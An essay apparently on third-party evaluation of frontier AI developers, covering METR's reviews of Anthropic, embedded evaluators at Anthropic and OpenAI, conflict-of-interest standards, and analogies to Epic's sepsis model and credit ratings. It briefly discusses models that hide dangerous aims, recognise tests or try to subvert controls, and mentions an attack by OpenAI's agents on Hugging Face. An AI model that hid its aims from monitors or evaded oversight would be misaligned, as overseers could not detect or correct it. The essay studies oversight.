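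Anthropic has not seen its models plotting against it, but that is reassuring only to the extent that it would have noticed. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is hiding dangerous aims, and the developer's monitoring then finds nothing. The suspicion should fall to about 1% if the monitoring would catch 90% of such models, but only to about 7% if it would catch 30%. A developer that overestimates its monitoring will therefore overestimate the safety of its models, even if it honestly reports everything it observes.

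Anthropic acknowledges this weakness. The limitations it lists include the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes. It also had Claude review the risk assessment and included the result. Claude may well find errors in a long technical argument, but its approval is not independent because it belongs to the model family being assessed.

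### METR agrees, for different reasons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the dangerous capabilities of AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This matters for the next model, because making models more capable removes the limits METR relied on.

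METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding the examples, but someone who read only the public version would have been more reassured than METR was.

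Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and they report that its feedback led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions. This is some evidence that a developer with a veto will tolerate criticism, but it is limited because the public sees only the reviews that developers allow, and reviewers who know about a veto may soften a draft before the developer reads it.

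METR has disagreed with Anthropic on other occasions. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from models automating research and development. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had extensive access to non-public data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could redact only non-public information from this review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made any redactions.

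Anthropic had written that threshold itself and had updated it since its previous risk report. A developer that sets the standard, revises it and then judges whether its models meet it has a good deal of freedom, even if each revision is sensible. METR could publicly contest the final judgment but could not make Anthropic correct it.

### Accenture's place inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting such evaluators and compared them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. On 18 September, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as a partner (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking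 models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

Anthropic says embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff. METR's reviewers could do none of this in October because they had only a finished report to read. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) called these sums commitments, a stronger term than Anthropic used. It also reported that Accenture's shares rose 7% in after-hours trading.

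Accenture, which will now assess whether Claude is safe, already uses Claude and helps to sell it. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Amodei called its largest deployment ever. The group's first product was to help clients adopt Claude Code and measure its value.

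A damaging finding would make Claude harder for both Anthropic and Accenture to sell. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators rules out other significant business between developer and evaluator, and Accenture clearly fails that condition. US rules already forbid credit rating agencies from rating securities they helped design. A similar ban for AI evaluators would stop one company from both installing Claude for clients and grading it.

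Accenture knows how large organisations use AI in practice, which could help it evaluate Claude in ways a small research group may not be able to. It would also share the embarrassment if Claude caused harm at one of its clients, but that harm is uncertain and may be years away, while Accenture earns money from sales now. Separate management and pay for Faculty's evaluators would reduce the conflict, though they would still work for a company that profits from Claude.

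According to Stanciuc, Anthropic pays Accenture directly because the pooled or government funding it prefers does not exist yet. That is a fair reason to pay an evaluator for now, since waiting for that funding could mean having no embedded evaluators. It does not explain why Anthropic chose a company with so much other business involving Claude.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI chose organisations that are closer to AI safety research and gave them less access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Goodfire, which analyses what happens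 inside models; and Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for overseeing AI.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot with unusual openness. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. They can use a handful of models and read the models' unedited reasoning, but Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

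In a longer pilot, six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table compares these two pilots with Accenture's arrangement.

| | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Five years of planned investment | Four months | Six weeks |
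| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Publication | No agreed standards when announced | Two reports, with redactions possible | One report, on released models only |

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo Research, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says it cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This prevents rumours from being reported as findings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the testimony most likely to embarrass it. Apollo Research may disclose a refusal by OpenAI, which should make OpenAI more reluctant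 to refuse.

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models, and outsiders have few other ways to learn about them. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will read them. The public will have to trust the committee to act on any alarming findings.

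OpenAI also influences what the assessors look for. In September it published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such delays are reasonable for security flaws, because early publication could help attackers. The assessor should still publish the original result alongside the repaired one, so that the public can see how the model did before OpenAI knew what to fix. METR does have some freedom over what it studies, since it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within one large training run that OpenAI has agreed to open.

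Some safety researchers thought the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners and its voluntary decision to act, but agreed that it had not met Altman's commitment.

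### The AEF-1 standard and its critics

Transluce will document the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Under AEF-1, the company that provides a system must not have organisational or financial control over its evaluator. Evaluators must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, complete a checklist, and disclose conflicts that bear on a particular evaluation, including any shares that a competitor of the system's provider holds in the evaluator.

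Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, written to fit the standard, lets it accept money from a developer for an evaluation if it discloses the payment publicly and requires the developer to do the same. It refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control. By November 2026, it had carried out no paid evaluations. In the OpenAI pilot, Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can redact it and results about internal models are banned, which shows that a developer can limit a report without paying for it.

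Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the forum in two posts. The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), argued that its twelve member organisations are too close to the companies they want to oversee. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman applied METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew every conflict would trust the assessment materially less, and suggested imagining oil companies in place of AI developers. Gyges made a similar case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), quoting METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

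People involved in the forum responded to the first post by pointing to AEF-1, and Bak-Coleman criticized that standard in a second post. The standard misses recent jobs and pending job offers because its checklist covers only evaluation staff's concurrent jobs with the developer or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman cites METR's November assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this itself, although the checklist question did not require it to. The talks do not seem to have led to a flattering result, since the same assessment led to the review that questioned whether Anthropic's models had already crossed a warning threshold. But nobody can know whether an evaluator without that job prospect would have been harsher, and a person negotiating for a job with a company should not be grading it.

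METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. One contributor had recently left OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman found no mention of this in the report's AEF-1 checklist. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. Evaluators could adopt that disclosure rule with almost no effort, but barring everyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years would deprive them of expertise, because many of the people who understand how these companies train models learned it by working there.

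AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a developer from controlling an organisation that evaluates its competitor. A possible example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still has the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under AEF-1. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He also compares Goodfire's assessment to contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

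When their experts write treatment guidelines, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count a link to a competing manufacturer as relevant. An expert with such a link may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI evaluator could similarly let a conflicted specialist explain how a system works while others judge the evidence. OpenAI's protocols for its pilot mention cool-off periods as well as conflict disclosures. If these periods delay moves between the assessors and OpenAI, as they usually do in government and finance, they would cover some of what AEF-1 misses.

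Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer, because even an unpaid evaluator may want the developer to invite it back. Transluce, for example, hopes to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, and OpenAI has not yet finalised the details. Better disclosure would not remove this pressure, because every evaluator faces it as long as the developer decides who gets access.

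### What Transluce's funding figures show

Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from people who work for AI developers. In 2025, it received 32% from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. It received nothing from the developers themselves.

These figures are much more useful than a general statement that an evaluator has industry donors. They show that Transluce could lose almost a third of its income if it lost the goodwill of Anthropic's staff, and that the likely direction of any bias depends on which company Transluce is assessing. A donor with Anthropic shares might dislike a harsh report on Anthropic but gain from one on OpenAI, so OpenAI has as much reason as the public to want this information.

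In its figures, Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money. A former employee who still holds millions of dollars in shares would not count, though their financial interest could be as large as a current employee's. Transluce's policy bars evaluators from work on a developer if they are employed by it or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant. Staff must report other conflicts, such as past consulting, and Transluce decides what to do about them.

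Even with disclosure, the public has to estimate how much a 32% share might matter. Transluce could reduce its dependence by finding other donors, but few people have both the money and the interest to fund this work, and many of those who do became rich through AI.

### What EU and California law require

EU and California law both let developers choose their evaluators. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but it does not generally require outside evaluators. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to also use independent external evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

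California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could meet the second requirement by reporting that it used none.

### Paying without choosing

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory common fund, which could let developers pay for evaluation without choosing the evaluator. The fund's administrator could keep a list of qualified organisations, draw one at random and appoint it for a fixed term, as researchers did with pollution auditors in a randomised trial in Gujarat. The developer could object to an organisation for a stated reason, such as a security problem or an investment from a competitor, but not because it had been strict with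 another developer.

This would deal with the problem of future access, since a harsh report would not affect an evaluator's chance of another assignment. It would also answer Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. But if developers controlled the administrator's board, they would indirectly regain the influence they had given up.

One practical objection to assigning evaluators at random is that few organisations have the necessary expertise. METR is already assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a random draw could give a developer an evaluator that knows less about its models than the one it would have picked. The administrator could match evaluators to tasks before the draw, so that, for example, only groups with experience of monitoring systems could test those systems. More money would also help enlarge the pool. Anthropic and Accenture together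 expect to spend an average of at least $400 million a year, which would support many new specialists even if neither company employed them.

Developers also worry about confidentiality. An embedded evaluator may see unreleased models, training methods and security weaknesses, and one that works with several companies could pass secrets between them. Developers therefore have a legitimate interest in who gets access. But an independent body could vet evaluators, and evaluators could work on the developer's own equipment, as Transluce will at OpenAI. Four competing developers took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, so they can evidently tolerate sharing an evaluator, at least voluntarily.

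Cost is a weaker objection, because evaluation costs about the same no matter who chooses the evaluator. Anthropic's expected share averages at least $200 million a year, which is 0.4% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in sales. The same amount would ruin a small company, so fees would have to depend on a developer's size or the risk its models pose. Government funding would spare small developers the expense, but a legislature could cut the budget after a report it disliked.

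A compulsory fund needs a law. Before one passes, developers could give an evaluator a four-year contract, pay for it in advance and agree to end it early only for reasons they publish. The evaluator could then write a harsh report in the first year without fearing for its income in the second, although it might become more cautious about criticizing the developer as renewal approached.

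## Epic's sepsis model and the hospitals that tested it

A customer with good records can test a product without waiting for the seller to give an evaluator access. Several US hospitals did this with a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that affects about one in three patients who die in hospital. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals, built the model and supplied its accuracy figures.

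Epic's sepsis model is a prediction model, not an AI agent, because it takes no action of its own. Every 15 or 20 minutes it turns a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, and the software alerts staff when the score passes a threshold set by the hospital. The model is easier to grade than an agent because the hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, although someone still has to decide what counts as sepsis and when it began.

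### The test at Michigan

Karandeep Singh, a doctor at the University of Michigan, chaired a committee overseeing machine learning in the university's hospitals. According to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation, he became curious about vendors that disclosed little about how well their tools worked. Michigan had a licence for Epic's sepsis model, and no outsider had checked it.

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and other Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). They counted a patient as having sepsis if the record met either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveillance definition or the Medicare definition, which requires two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one failing organ, all within six hours.

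Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and two without it score 6 and 2, the model ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.75.

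Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of at least 0.76, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, although it raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays. About one in eight of those alerts was for a patient with sepsis. If staff had rechecked patients every time the score passed the threshold, they would have made 109 checks for each patient who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

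The study also measured how often the model caught sepsis that doctors had not. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time. News reports gave this as 7% of all 2,552 cases, which is a little unfair to Epic because doctors treated most of those patients promptly without help. About 680 other patients got neither an alert nor timely antibiotics, so the model caught roughly a fifth of the cases in which a warning could have helped most. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each of the 183 patients.

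### Where the gap came from

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that Epic's definitions of sepsis and its onset differed from the Michigan team's, but did not accuse Epic of misreporting. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way is trained to predict the sepsis that doctors recognise, at about the time they recognise it.

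In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much timing can matter. Using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, they kept the model, the definition of sepsis and the alert threshold fixed and changed only which predictions counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
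| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A seller could truthfully report the first row, but it includes predictions made after a patient already has sepsis, which are useless as warnings. The second row, which uses the 2021 study's method, still favors Epic because in 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score. In the third row, which covers the period when a warning would be most useful, the model did no better than chance.

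Some of the drop between the last two rows occurs because less information is available earlier in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders as an input, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, and perhaps the extra 0.06 came from the model's reliance on what doctors were doing.

The 0.13 gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's is only about half the difference between the first two rows. Timing alone could therefore explain the whole gap, but no published test seems to separate the effect of timing from that of the definition of sepsis. The mix of patients probably mattered too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several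 illnesses at once.

### Epic's reply

Jercich quotes Epic's response in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, and that customers had "complete transparency" into the model.

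Epic was right that a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but a higher threshold would also have missed more cases. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUC, which compares patients' scores without using one. Epic's transparency towards customers doesn't help a hospital that is still deciding whether to buy the model, unless a customer publishes what it finds.

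Epic also cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where deaths from sepsis fell after the alerts began. That study identified sepsis from billing codes and reported an AUC of 0.83. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that staff watching for sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if no more patients survived.

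Later evidence mostly supports Michigan's result for the original model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside studies of several Epic tools and found an average AUC of 0.65 for sepsis, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models.

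### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021 and released it in 2022. The Michigan study appeared four months after the work began, so criticism from that study can't have prompted it. The new model uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. The definition appeared in 2016, after the first model's training data but two years before Epic released that model.

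*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that use it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had given the researchers in a video meeting. This was a real improvement on the old model, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors acted, the new model still scored 0.80 to 0.90.

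False alarms remain common. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, which supports Epic's argument that each hospital must choose its own.

The test also followed a recommendation from Epic that helped the model. The new version is unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour before a count was available. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the model where it is meant to work, but a hospital also needs to know about the excluded cases. If those count as missed, the 60% falls to 42%.

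Dutta and colleagues showed how much the definition of sepsis can still change the model's measured performance. They ran the new model on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system and graded it against three definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under a version of Medicare's definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the CDC's. Although the AUC was highest under Medicare's definition, fewer patients meet it, and only 6.8% of flagged patients had sepsis by that definition, compared with 11.4% under Sepsis-3. Those percentages are for the thresholds that best balanced missed cases against false alarms.

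The measured accuracy also depends on whether a study evaluates whole hospital stays or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, first gave each hospital stay a single score, as most studies do. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for the rest it was the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. They then checked, hour by hour, whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. This hourly test is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience, and on it the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. However, Tuttle and colleagues used the version without local training. Dutta and colleagues' locally trained model had an AUC of 0.84 over the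 same eight-hour horizon.

Even the Sepsis-3 definition may place the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At Emory, the new model's typical warning came 1.9 hours before onset.

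### An advertised error rate in Texas

Hospitals could check Epic's figure because sepsis eventually shows up in their records, but errors in written summaries are harder to count. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI software that drafts summaries of patients' records. Healthcare Dive reported that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement produced by the AI. The two rates have the same limit, so the claims differ only in what Pieces meant by "critical" and "severe".

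In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced an agreement with Pieces, whose products at least four major Texas hospitals were using (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). The state alleged that the company's stated error rates were probably inaccurate and may have broken its consumer protection law. No court ruled on the allegations. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said the state's press release misrepresented the agreement, which involved no financial settlement.

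The agreement requires Pieces to explain clearly in its advertising what such measures mean, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the measures. The terms last five years, though the state can end them after one.

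A hospital would learn much more from an audit than from a definition, but the audit would be a large job. If a reviewer finds no errors in n summaries, the true rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). Supporting a claim of less than one in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, which was enough for the audit, but checking 300,000 at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours. A company claiming such a rate must have either spent a great deal on checking or relied on automated graders, and a buyer should ask which.

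### What a hospital needs to run its own test

The best time to test a sepsis model is before staff see its alerts. Mass General Brigham ran Epic's new model for more than five months, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. Live alerts can distort a test because, under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can help make the patient count as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model arrived.

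A hospital also needs staff who can extract reliable outcome data from its records. At Michigan, analysts and engineers checked by hand that their software was finding the right orders and treatments. Many hospitals lack such staff. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, Nong and colleagues found that 65% used predictive models, and that 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their records software. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias.

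Testing was more common at hospitals that had high profit margins or belonged to a larger system. It was also more common at hospitals that built their own models than at those that bought them, even though builders have a conflict of interest when they grade their own work. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, according to ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office. Most did some evaluation, but fewer evaluated all or most of their models. Small, rural and independent hospitals were slower to adopt predictive AI.

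Poorer hospitals can still take part in testing with help. MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that serves many poor patients, was one of Wong and colleagues' four sites. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the original model in two county emergency departments, done in a partnership between a medical school and Houston's public health system.

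Small hospitals could test the model too. A hospital with 2,000 stays a year, 80 of them with sepsis, could measure an AUC near 0.63 to within about 0.07, which is enough to cast doubt on a claim of 0.76. With 500 stays and 20 cases, the margin grows to about 0.13, so the hospital would need several years of data or help from other hospitals. The four hospital systems in Wong and colleagues' study each analysed their own data and pooled only the results, so they didn't have to share patient records. Small hospitals could do the same if someone else wrote the analysis software.

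Finally, a hospital needs the right to publish. Under a ban like the one in Intercom's terms, Michigan could have protected its own patients but not warned anyone else. Even after publication, other clients may not act. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's original model.

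## Credit rating agencies and payment by the companies they rate

An investor who buys a ten-year bond may wait years to learn whether the borrower will repay. Many investors therefore rely on a credit rating, which is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts. Since the 1970s, the large agencies have charged the borrowers they rate. Researchers can test the effects of this arrangement because they have decades of ratings to compare with what happened to the debts.

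### How borrowers came to pay

S&P rates borrowers from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to C, with D for default. Plus and minus signs subdivide most of these categories, and one step on the resulting scale, such as from A to A-, is called a notch. Moody's uses different symbols for an equivalent scale. Debt rated BBB- or higher counts as investment grade.

Rules and contracts refer to ratings, so a one-notch difference can determine who may buy a bond. Indian mutual funds, for example, can't buy debt rated below BBB-. US insurers use ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold against their investments, according to staff of the US securities regulator, the SEC (2025). An insurer with highly rated bonds can hold less capital, so some users of ratings welcome generous ones. US law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them,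 so it doesn't check whether borrowers deserve their ratings.

Moody's began in 1900 as a publisher of statistics on stocks and bonds, and agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. But subscribers could pass a rating on to people who hadn't paid for it. Moody's began charging issuers, the borrowers that sell bonds, in 1970, and S&P adopted this arrangement, called issuer-pays, in July 1974. Slides from a Competition Policy International webinar link the change to fear of the photocopier. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper by Cole and Cooley (2023), argues that payment by investors is efficient if agencies can overcome the problem of subscribers sharing ratings.

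An issuer wants a high rating because investors then accept a lower interest rate. It can approach several agencies and hire the most generous one, a practice called rating shopping. This can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest. The same can happen when a seller of AI agents chooses the most generous of several judges.

### S&P's switch in 1974

For about four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to estimate what the change did to S&P's ratings. They took corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 and compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bond:

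effect of the switch = (S&P's rating − Moody's rating, after July 1974) − (S&P's rating − Moody's rating, before)

Using Moody's as a benchmark removes the effects of anything that affected both agencies, such as a recession. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose to match them afterwards. In a summary of the paper, Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The increase reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

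S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had weaker credit and so more to gain from a higher rating. That pattern suggests favouritism, but the comparison can't show which agency was right before 1974. S&P may have been too strict while investors were paying, and better contact with issuers may have corrected its mistakes.

### Consulting clients in India

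The Indian evidence comes closer to settling whether higher ratings were deserved. In 2010, India's securities regulator ordered agencies to disclose which of the companies they rated also paid them for other services, such as advice on managing risk. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, matched these disclosures to 26,760 ratings of 7,083 companies, each the average of one agency's ratings of a company in one year.

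Consulting clients had ratings about three notches higher than other companies in the same industry. Larger and more profitable companies bought more consulting, which probably explains most of that difference. Baghai and Becker therefore compared different agencies' ratings of the same company in the same year. The agency with the consulting contract rated the company about 0.3 notches higher than agencies without one. The difference was about one notch for companies that were close to an important threshold and had received conflicting ratings, but Baghai and Becker advise caution about this result because they selected those companies partly by their ratings.

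The median consulting client paid only about 520,000 rupees a year, or roughly $7,600. The agencies sold their consulting through separate subsidiaries, with firewalls between the consultants and the rating analysts. The difference in ratings appeared anyway, which is a reason to doubt that Accenture could remove its conflict of interest just by managing Faculty's evaluators separately.

An agency that advises a company may know it better than other agencies do, so its higher rating could be the accurate one. Defaults can help show whether the higher rating reflects favourable treatment or better knowledge. The table, calculated from Baghai and Becker's counts, shows how often a default followed each rating and how many of the ratings went to the agency's own consulting clients.

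| Rating | Followed by a default the next year | Given to a consulting client |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0% | 31% |
| AA | 0% | 14% |
| A | 0.8% | 5% |
| BBB | 2.3% | 2% |
| BB | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| B | 13.5% | 0.4% |
| C | 27.3% | 1.3% |

Suppose an agency gives its consulting clients a BBB when its competitors would give them a BB. If the agency knows about real strengths that the others have missed, about 2.3% of these clients should default in the following year, like other BBB companies. If it is being generous, the figure should be closer to 5.4%.

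Baghai and Becker found that consulting clients defaulted more often than other companies with the same rating, by about one percentage point, compared with an average default rate of 3.8%. Clients would have defaulted less often if the agencies had discovered hidden strengths in them or if the agencies' advice had made them safer, so the result counts against both ideas.

No company rated AAA or AA defaulted, so the default data cannot show whether an agency gave an AAA to a company that deserved an AA. About two-thirds of the consulting clients' ratings were in those two categories. Below investment grade, consulting clients' default rate was about 12 percentage points higher, but that estimate is based on only about 46 ratings.

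The defaults also do not show who was at fault. The agencies may have favoured good customers, or the customers may have learned from the consultants how to satisfy the agencies' models, which resembles Mercor's tuning loop. Investors who rely on the rating lose money in either case.

### Companies that Moody's owners had invested in

An agency's owners can create a conflict of interest even if its clients buy only ratings. Moody's became a listed company in October 2000. Over the next decade, its two largest shareholders were Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, with an average stake of 16.4%, and the fund manager Davis Selected Advisors, with 6.9%. Both also owned shares in companies whose bonds Moody's rated.

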